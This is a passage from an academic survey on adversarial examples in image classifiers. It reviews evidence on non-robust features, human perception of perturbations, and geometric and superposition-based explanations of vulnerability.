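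Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's label, so they should contain few useful non-robust features. When the researchers relabelled each image as the next class, the new network gave the true label to only 5.8% of clean images and the next class to 65.5%. The accuracy in the main experiment therefore depended on perturbations that could fool the network they were made for.

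After random relabelling, the same kind of perturbation still produced 25.2% accuracy, well above chance. This may be leakage from visible features, since accuracy was below chance with fixed relabelling. If so, leakage could also explain part of the 63.3% in the main experiment, but it cannot explain the 43.7%.

### Whether the new network merely copies the old one

The perturbations came from a network trained on correct labels. Eric Wallace therefore objected, in the same discussion, that the new network might have recovered the old network's knowledge without learning anything from the images themselves. He showed that a network can learn from incorrectly labelled data in other settings too. For example, suppose a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on that mistake could learn that green goes with frogs and classify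 some real frogs correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network cannot simply be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They accept that the second network may copy features, which is close to their own hypothesis. Copied features would help on new images only if they predicted those images' labels.

This reply makes a convincing case that the patterns are useful, but it doesn't establish how much of each perturbation consists of them. The accuracies measure what a network can learn from tens of thousands of perturbations together, and a weak useful pattern in each could be enough. The rest of each perturbation could exploit some peculiarity of the network used to make it.

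In the same discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer gave evidence that doesn't involve attacks. They showed that networks can learn to classify images from high-frequency content alone, the fine detail that looks meaningless to people. Natural images therefore contain predictive patterns that people hardly use.

Such patterns complicate the use of saliency maps. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. If they are right, methods that clean up a noisy map so that it looks better to people could hide what the network uses.

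### Perturbations that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran showed that not every adversarial example contains a useful pattern. He expected PGD to add features of the target class to an image. For instance, an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane might make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

To avoid this, he trained ten other ResNet-18 networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ on the same task as the target network $f$. His attack minimises

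$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target label $t$, and the second keeps the other networks on the original label $y$. With changes limited to 8/255 per colour value, the attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.6% for PGD. But its perturbations led a newly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

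Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. "True label" is the new network's accuracy on clean images, and "next class" is how often it gave the label it would have learned from the visible objects in its training set.

| Experiment | Perturbation | True label | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | PGD, Euclidean limit 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
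| Nakkiran | PGD, Euclidean limit 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | modified attack, Euclidean limit 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | PGD, maximum-norm limit 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | modified attack, maximum-norm limit 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new networks trained on images from the modified attack learned almost entirely from the visible objects. A small perturbation can therefore change a network's label without adding a pattern that helps another network classify natural images. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that "bugs" are also abundant.

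In his own PGD experiments with the maximum-norm limit, the new network learned more from the objects than from the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues observed. The amount of useful evidence in a perturbation seems to depend on the type of attack and its settings.

However, the modified attack may add evidence for the original class as well as remove useful patterns, because its second term rewards changes that raise the other ten networks' confidence in the original label. If a picture of a dog is given extra dog features and labelled "frog", a new network will learn to call dogs "frogs" even if the perturbation also contains some frog features. Random relabelling would help to test this, because the original class would no longer predict the new label.

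Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the black images from the white ones even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip the network's prediction on almost any test image.

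The network still resisted attack after a single pass through the training data. It became vulnerable later, when it had to change its output sharply over short distances to fit the wrong labels. In this case the perturbation exploits what the network memorised, and there is no subtle black-or-white pattern to add.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing other faults in a network would not make it resistant. They also think Nakkiran's results support their proposed link between useful features and transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others.

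Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

A changed label therefore has no single explanation. A perturbation that transfers widely is likely to contain patterns that many networks have learned to use, which is evidence that they are processing the image in the ordinary way. One that fools only one network may depend on an accident of that network's training, though that alone does not make the hidden activity abnormal.

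### Whether other training methods find the same patterns useful

A pattern might be useful to networks trained on labels but not to networks trained in other ways. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using a different kind of dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had also devised. Each image is a photograph slightly altered to match a second photograph in an ordinary network's last hidden layer, as in Sabour and colleagues' attack, and given the second photograph's label. A new network trained on these images reached 87.7% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images.

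Li and colleagues trained networks on these images with four methods. Supervised learning uses the labels, but the other three do not:

- contrastive learning teaches a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion modelling teaches it to remove noise.

They then trained a linear layer to predict the labels from each network's hidden activity. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images. They also tested a dataset made the same way but with an adversarially trained network, so it should contain mainly robust features. These are the results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

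| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The non-robust features kept about two-thirds of their value under supervised learning but lost most of it under the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that they are shortcuts tied to a training method, not real features of the images. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

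That comparison goes too far. A backdoor mark predicts the label only in images the attacker has marked, whereas the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments predicted the labels of unaltered photographs. These patterns must therefore occur in natural images, whatever their origin.

The low scores may also have a simpler explanation. In these datasets, the object a person sees has little or no connection with the label, so supervised training directs the network towards the faint pattern that does predict the label. A network that learns without labels lacks this guidance and mainly needs the visible picture to fill in a hidden patch, so it might overlook a real but faint pattern.

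Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. The gap was smaller for a simplified version of the contrastive attack, which pushed the hidden activity away from its original values and reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

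Li and colleagues also challenge a finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on the dataset of robust features produced a network that resisted attack. That finding suggested that the data alone could account for much of the vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 48.2% accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary network. But Li and colleagues measured only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for a network trained on such data. They argue that both the data and the model contribute to the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis put more weight on the model and attribute adversarial examples to superposition.

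### Recognisable patterns and predictive artefacts

If perturbations contain evidence for the target class, a person might be able to see that evidence once it is strong enough. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) argue in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* that this is possible even for ordinary networks. Because a perturbation made for one image reflects that image's details, they compute a single perturbation that pushes many images towards the same target label.

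One version of Akhtar and colleagues' attack targets a whole category, making a ResNet-50 label ostriches "German shepherd" while limiting the effect on other classes, such as jellyfish. The resulting perturbations contain regular geometric patterns. A second version, designed to explain the network, drops the restriction to one category. It starts from a seed image and strengthens the parts of the perturbation that most strongly activate the network's deeper layers. The patterns then begin to resemble visible features of the target class. They take this as evidence against the view that ordinary networks and people respond to fundamentally different things.

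The results are consistent with the frog-like shapes that appear when researchers average perturbations from several networks. But the procedure selects and amplifies patterns that recur across many images. It shows what the network associates with "German shepherd", which may not be what changed the label in a particular imperceptible attack. Nakkiran's perturbations, for example, might show no such pattern.

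Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, questions whether a predictive pattern must be a real property of the object. He argues that the debate has considered only signal and noise and has neglected artefacts, which are by-products of how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a useful artefact because it helps to locate a light source. But its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light, and a viewer who took it for an object in the scene would be mistaken.

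Non-robust features could similarly arise from the interaction between natural images and the way a network processes them, and still predict labels reliably. Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot recognise it. Some birds, for example, see real colour contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most humans.

He suggests several ways to tell the difference. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which patterns, as they have for the checkerboard textures that some image generators leave in their output. They could also check whether very different methods find the same pattern, or intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes as expected. Li and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, and their results give some support to the view that these features are artefacts of supervised training.

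Whether a pattern is a signal or an artefact matters less for the dispute over distorted reasoning than it may seem. If an artefact helped the network classify natural images, the network uses it in the ordinary way when a perturbation reproduces it. The distinction does affect whether we should call the pattern evidence about the object, since an artefact may have little to do with pandas or gibbons even when the network processes the attacked image normally.

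### Brief viewing of perturbed images

Experiments on people also test whether perturbations contain more than a network's peculiarities. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once, since these were the most likely to transfer to people. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does, which kept the attack from relying on detail that viewers could not see.

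The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean images, so a small effect of the perturbation is easier to measure. Brief viewing also limits feedback between brain areas and is thought to make human vision more like a network that processes an image in a single pass.

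There were four kinds of image:

- a clean image;
- an image with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair;
- an image with the same kind of perturbation turned upside down;
- an image of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two classes.

The upside-down perturbation has almost the same statistics as the upright one. If it lowers people's accuracy less, a general loss of image quality can't fully explain the upright perturbation's effect. But the upright perturbation could still lower accuracy more just because it lines up with features of the image, for instance by obscuring a cat's ears, without adding anything dog-like.

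The aeroplane images address that possibility because neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct, so the perturbation has no correct answer to obscure. If people choose "dog" more often when the perturbation favours "dog", it must contain something they associate with dogs. This test is close to a human version of the relabelling experiment.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that perturbations which transfer strongly between networks influence people's choices under these conditions. This supports the view that some perturbations contain information about the target class that is not specific to artificial networks.

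The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues is much weaker evidence about imperceptible perturbations, because they deliberately made their changes large enough to notice. The changes were 32/255, or 40/255 for the aeroplane images, which is eight to ten times the common limit of 4/255. The researchers judged that a person with unlimited time would still give the original label, so the images count as adversarial examples.

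### Guessing what a network will answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled a network and asked which label the network had chosen. The images ranged from patterns like television static to handwritten digits, natural photographs and 3D objects. For most of the images, people picked the network's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks associate labels with at least some of the same image features.

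As Buckner describes their explanation for this, a network may capture what an image looks like but be unable to distinguish that from what the image is. A person, by contrast, can see that a striped pattern resembles a school bus without believing that it is one.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the result. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and between images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, which were easier to make because there were few labels to choose from. For example, a few yellow patches are enough to choose "school bus" over "panda", but they don't help someone choose between "school bus" and "taxi".

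In five experiments, that study varied the images, the available labels, the attack method and the network's training data. When it controlled for these factors, agreement between people and networks fell nearly to chance. People seldom agreed with the networks even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label. Above-chance guessing therefore depends heavily on experimental design.

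Many of these images were also nothing like a photograph with an imperceptible change. A person who guesses that a network will label a striped pattern a bus is using plainly visible features, so the guess tells us little about whether a faint perturbation contains evidence that a person could use.

Some studies test whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's mistakes on hard but unperturbed photographs. They are only indirectly relevant here, because a map could help viewers with these ordinary errors and still mislead them about an attacked image, or the reverse.

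### Not seeing a change and not being influenced by it

A perturbation may slightly influence a person who doesn't notice it. A person may also notice faint speckles on a picture of a cat and still have no doubt that it is a cat. Visibility and influence therefore require different experiments. To measure visibility, researchers can show a clean and an altered image and ask which is which, as Dutta and Zhang did with their localised attack. To measure influence, they need to ask what the picture shows, or which of two pictures looks more like the target class.

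The pathologist in Foote and colleagues' study labeled the attacked images, and the labels hardly changed. But with 20 tissue patches, the study could detect only a large effect. Suppose a perturbation towards "cat" makes people choose the altered picture as the more cat-like one 52% of the time, when chance would be 50%. That difference reaches two standard errors only after about 2,500 choices, so a researcher who looked at a few dozen examples would conclude that the perturbation had no effect.

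In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle perturbations made for networks also influenced people. Their results challenge the common assumption that people are immune. On that assumption, a person might dismiss a perturbation as a harmless flaw in the image even when it makes a network confidently relabel an elephant as a clock.

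Perturbations can influence people without causing them to make the network's error. An attack can change a network's answer from a confident "elephant" to a confident "clock". A person who slightly prefers the altered image when asked about clocks would still call it an elephant. The network and the person could be responding to the same pattern but giving it very different weight. That would fit the claim that perturbations contain evidence people mostly disregard, and count against the idea that the evidence exists only for machines.

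The experiment would be more informative if it also included the perturbations Nakkiran designed to fool a single network. If people respond to patterns that belong to the target class, his perturbations should influence them less than PGD perturbations of the same size. If both kinds have the same effect, the influence on people probably depends little on the features networks share.

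## Theory and small-model experiments on why tiny changes suffice

The retraining experiments suggest that some perturbations contain patterns that predict the new label, but they don't explain why such a faint pattern can affect the classifier's output more than a clearly visible panda. Several theories attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, the set of images for which two classes tie. More recent work examines how a network fits its features into a hidden layer.

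### Many small changes adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the average size of a weight is $m$. Moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A larger image therefore allows a larger change in the score for the same $\varepsilon$. This is how changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value could alter the label assigned by the linear classifier with 150,528 pixel values.

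Random noise is much less effective than an adversarial perturbation because its changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have size $m$ and each of the $n$ pixel values moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the typical change in the score is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 150{,}528$, that is 388 times smaller than the adversarial change of $\varepsilon mn$.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this extends to deep networks because designers choose nearly linear units, such as rectifiers, to make the networks easy to train. As evidence, they cite how well a single step along the signs of the gradient works. With an $\varepsilon$ of .25, such a step made a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

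On this account, the network processes an attacked image in the ordinary way, but that doesn't make its reasoning sound. Goodfellow and colleagues call what classifiers have learned a "Potemkin village", a facade that works on natural data but fails on inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative change stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, and trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a wide gap between the classes, on each version. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of digits. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large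 ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. But enlarging an image adds hardly any new patterns, so the experiment doesn't rule out that many weak, separate patterns could together make a classifier vulnerable.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. Changing an image along the classifier's gradient until its label changes turns a black right half grey and then white, so a person would change the label too. A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions therefore has adversarial examples only if its weights respond to patterns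 that people disregard.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many linear regions, more than a path in a random direction does. It concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation's assumption that a deep network is nearly linear around an image. That conclusion may be too strong, because a count of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them. If the slope changes only slightly at each crossing, the effects of the pixel changes can still add up almost as they do in a linear model.

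### Rare errors in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggest that a low rate of ordinary errors may be enough for tiny changes to cause misclassification. They trained a network with two hidden layers on an artificial task, telling whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

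A version of PGD that keeps each point on its sphere still found errors. The nearest error was, on average, 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how errors can be both rare and close. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

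$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share $p$ of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and one error in a million gives 0.21. Reducing errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Even a cap around the pole that holds just 1% of the surface must reach nearly to the equator. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit.

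They also studied a simpler network whose decision boundary has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 lay outside that range, but the estimated error rate was 10<sup>-11</sup> or lower. A typical point is spread over all the coordinates, so the faults average out. An attack moves the point towards the faulty coordinates, where they no longer do.

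In this task, the attacked points lie on the same sphere as the training data, so they are as legitimate as any others. The attack exposes existing faults, so a classifier can be vulnerable even on normal inputs.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. With unlimited training data, the simpler network became perfect. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after modest training, makes almost no errors on this task on either natural or adversarial inputs. Natural photographs are unlikely to be spread evenly over a sphere. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the theorem alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

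The two spheres are only 0.3 apart, so an error at a distance of 0.18 is more than halfway to the other class. In image attacks, by contrast, an imperceptible perturbation covers only a small fraction of the distance between a photograph of a panda and one of a gibbon.

### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction of little variation with almost no effect on the images' labels, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to every image.

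In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. If the images did not vary in that direction at all, the distance from each image to the boundary would shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{\cos 81^\circ}{\cos 9^\circ} \approx 0.16,$$

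so a perturbation less than a sixth as long would change the label. Random noise seldom points in that particular direction, so the classifier would still withstand it.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a related condition for when both the classifier and the true rule are linear. An image has adversarial examples if it is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. If the two boundaries meet at a large angle, it has them even when it is closer to the true boundary.

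Some tilting of the boundary can make a classifier more accurate, because a direction in which images vary only a little may still help to separate the classes, but it also makes the classifier easier to attack. Once accuracy stops improving, more tilting only makes the classifier easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin attribute this excess tilting to overfitting, and report that suitable regularisation, which discourages overly complex boundaries, prevents it in support vector machines.

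The worthwhile tilt resembles a useful non-robust feature, because a perturbation in that direction adds evidence that also helps classify natural images. The excess tilt is closer to the "bugs" that Nakkiran found, since the classifier responds to a pattern that carries no information about the class. In both cases the classifier computes its usual weighted sum. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't establish how much of a deep network's vulnerability comes from either kind of tilt.

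### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the data manifold, the surface that natural images lie on or near. Training uses only images near this surface, so elsewhere the network's decision boundary can take whatever shape makes learning easiest.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training has two phases. In the first, the decision boundary moves close to the surface on which the images lie and runs nearly parallel to it. In the second, the boundary bends into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below pictures of cats, for example, and just above pictures of guacamole. In small networks trained on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions, the boundary first approached the data and then bent.

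To make the network label a cat picture "guacamole", an attack only needs to move the picture off the surface and across the nearest dimple. This movement is roughly at right angles to the direction of real guacamole pictures, so the perturbation looks like noise. Shamir and colleagues call the result a pseudo-image, which the network labels "guacamole" even though it looks nothing like guacamole.

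This account fits the abnormal-activity reading better than the other geometric accounts do, because it places attacked images outside the region where natural images lie. But that region is in pixel space, and an image can be unnatural there and still produce ordinary activity in a later layer, as Sabour and colleagues' images did.

The account is harder to reconcile with evidence that perturbations contain something of the target class, such as the frog-like shapes in averaged perturbations. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment. The second network's boundary first moves close to the shifted images and then bends away from them, which leaves it almost where the first network's boundary was. They say this needn't contradict the explanation based on non-robust features. However, Nakkiran's perturbations also crossed the first network's boundary,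 and a second network learned almost nothing useful from them. Explaining this would require the further assumption that networks share only some of the directions that lead off the surface.

Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the shortest route across the boundary runs partly along the surface, towards real images of the other class. This would explain why large perturbations made for networks trained this way look like the target class.

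### Five features in a plane

Superposition may explain which features a perturbation changes, whereas geometric accounts only describe where a boundary lies. If a network needs more features than a hidden layer has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles. This arrangement works well enough if only a few features are active at a time.

If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the hidden activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. When every direction has length 1, projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

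$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference, the spurious signal from features whose directions overlap with it.

In a small example, a two-dimensional hidden layer represents five features, A to E, as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. Each feature is also a class, and the correct label is the strongest feature. Each class's logit is the projection of the hidden activation onto that class's vector. If only A is active, with a strength of 1, A's logit is 1. The logits of its neighbours, B and E, are 0.309, and those of C and D are −0.809.

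Suppose an attacker wants to change the label from A to B. Increasing feature $i$ by one unit changes B's lead over A by $v_i \cdot (v_B - v_A)$. The smallest perturbation that changes the label, measured by Euclidean length, changes each feature in proportion to that effect.

| Feature | Direction | Effect on B's lead over A | Strength before | Strength at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | −0.691 | 1 | 0.86 |
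| B | 72° | 0.691 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 144° | 1.118 | 0 | 0.22 |
| D | 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 288° | −1.118 | 0 | −0.22 |

The perturbation changes C and E the most, even though the attack concerns only A and B. C's direction is 72 degrees from B's and 144 degrees from A's, so adding C raises B's logit and lowers A's. Reducing E has the same effect. Together, C and E account for 72% of the change in B's lead over A.

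The two logits tie at a perturbation length of 0.37. At that point, A still has by far the most evidence, so a slightly longer perturbation produces a wrong label. If all five directions were at right angles, the attacker could only lower A and raise B, and a tie would require a length of 0.71. Both features would then have a strength of 0.5, so the input really would be ambiguous.

This example allows features to go negative, as E does. If they had to stay at zero or above, the smallest perturbation that produces a tie would use only A, B and C. It would have a length of 0.47, with A at 0.78 and C at 0.35 at the tie, so it would still be smaller than the one needed with directions at right angles.

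A real layer may have thousands of overlapping features, and an attacker can change each one slightly. The effects add up, as the effects of small pixel changes do in Goodfellow and colleagues' account.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that attacks can exploit interference in this way and demonstrated it in small networks. These networks compress a list of features into fewer hidden values and then try to reconstruct the list. The researchers calculated the perturbation that would most disturb each output feature and used the worst of these as the attack. Gorton and Lewis reproduced the experiment and found a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability.

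Gorton and Lewis extended this work with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden values. If $W$ is the matrix that does the compressing, the reconstruction is

$$x' = \max\big(0,\ W^{\top} W x + b\big),$$

where the constants $b$ are usually negative and suppress weak interference. To vary the amount of superposition, they changed how often each feature was active in the training data. When features are rarely active together, interference causes fewer errors, so a network can afford to represent more of them. They trained 30 networks in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time. They then attacked each one with a single gradient step whose length was 10% of the average input's.

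Networks that represented more features per hidden dimension were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as how many there are.

In the reverse experiment, half of the training loss came from attacked inputs. The networks trained this way became more resistant to attack and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks the paper shows in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the resistant one.

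The results support a causal link in both directions, with two reservations. First, changing how often features are active also changes the inputs that the attack starts from. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, and the networks trained on attacks show a similar trend without a change in the data. Second, these networks have no labels, so "vulnerable" means that a small change to the input causes a large reconstruction error, which is related to misclassification but not the same.

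Gorton and Lewis's evidence for image classifiers is indirect. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of different sizes, and trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activity, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. The more resistant the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activity with the same number of features. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

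Another possible explanation is that training against attacks discards information and leaves activity that varies in fewer ways. An autoencoder could reconstruct such activity more easily even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. The exact setup is also somewhat unclear, because the paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 values, which fit a ResNet-50, whereas those of a ResNet-18 run from 64 to 512.

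Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. They still think superposition is a major factor, and possibly the main one.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the correct label can be recomputed after an attack. Each input contains several numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network uses a matrix $W_e$ to compress the input into $m$ hidden values, fewer than the number of classes $k$. It then computes each class's logit by projecting the hidden values onto that class's direction $w_c$. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's label but not the correct one.

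They prove that the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that does most to raise class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

In the five-feature example, this formula gives the effects listed in the table. Cosine similarity was then used to measure how closely the formula matched the perturbations that PGD found.

| Classes | Hidden values | Cosine with PGD | Cosine with a random direction |
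|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

These figures are less impressive than they look. The network is linear, so $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$ is the gradient of the difference between two logits. PGD follows closely related gradients, so its perturbations should match this direction whether or not the class directions overlap. A version with rectifiers at the output gave almost the same results.

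Experiments that change the overlaps directly provide better evidence. When the hidden layer had one value per class, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. The next table shows accuracy under attack as the number of classes per hidden value rises.

| Hidden values | 1 class per value | 2 classes per value | 3 classes per value | 4 classes per value |
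|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The researchers also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This supports the claim that an attack spreads to unrelated features because their directions overlap.

Superposition may also help explain why a perturbation made for one network can fool another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes were active in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to be active together with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same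 arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

They also prove that two networks share the same optimal attacks if one network's feature directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's. The optimal attacks therefore depend on the angles between features, which rotating or mirroring doesn't change.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test whether the same pattern appears in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, the overlaps predict that class $c$'s logit will change in proportion to

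$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

They compared this with how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards each class, measured by the gradient of that class's logit. They left out the source and target classes, because the attack changes those by design. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

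The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for PGD with a budget of 2/255. Average overlap is the mean absolute cosine between two class directions, and the correlation measures how well the overlaps predicted the attack's effect on the other eight classes.

| Width of bottleneck | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
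| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations fit the theory, but some correlation would arise anyway in a layer with only two hidden values, because an attack has few directions to choose from. If the class directions were evenly spread around a circle and the hidden activity moved in a random direction that favoured the target over the source, the average correlation would be about 0.64. The observed 0.89 is clearly higher than this baseline, which is a more appropriate comparison than zero.

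The last column is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between class directions but hardly improved accuracy under attack. The widest network kept 15% of its clean accuracy, compared with 20% for the narrowest. The overlaps in this layer therefore affect which other classes an attack disturbs, but they don't account for most of the vulnerability. Features in earlier layers may also interfere with one another, but this experiment didn't measure that.

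Stevinson and colleagues instead use the same accuracies to argue that lower capacity alone doesn't explain why narrow networks are vulnerable. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, but accuracy under attack stayed low.

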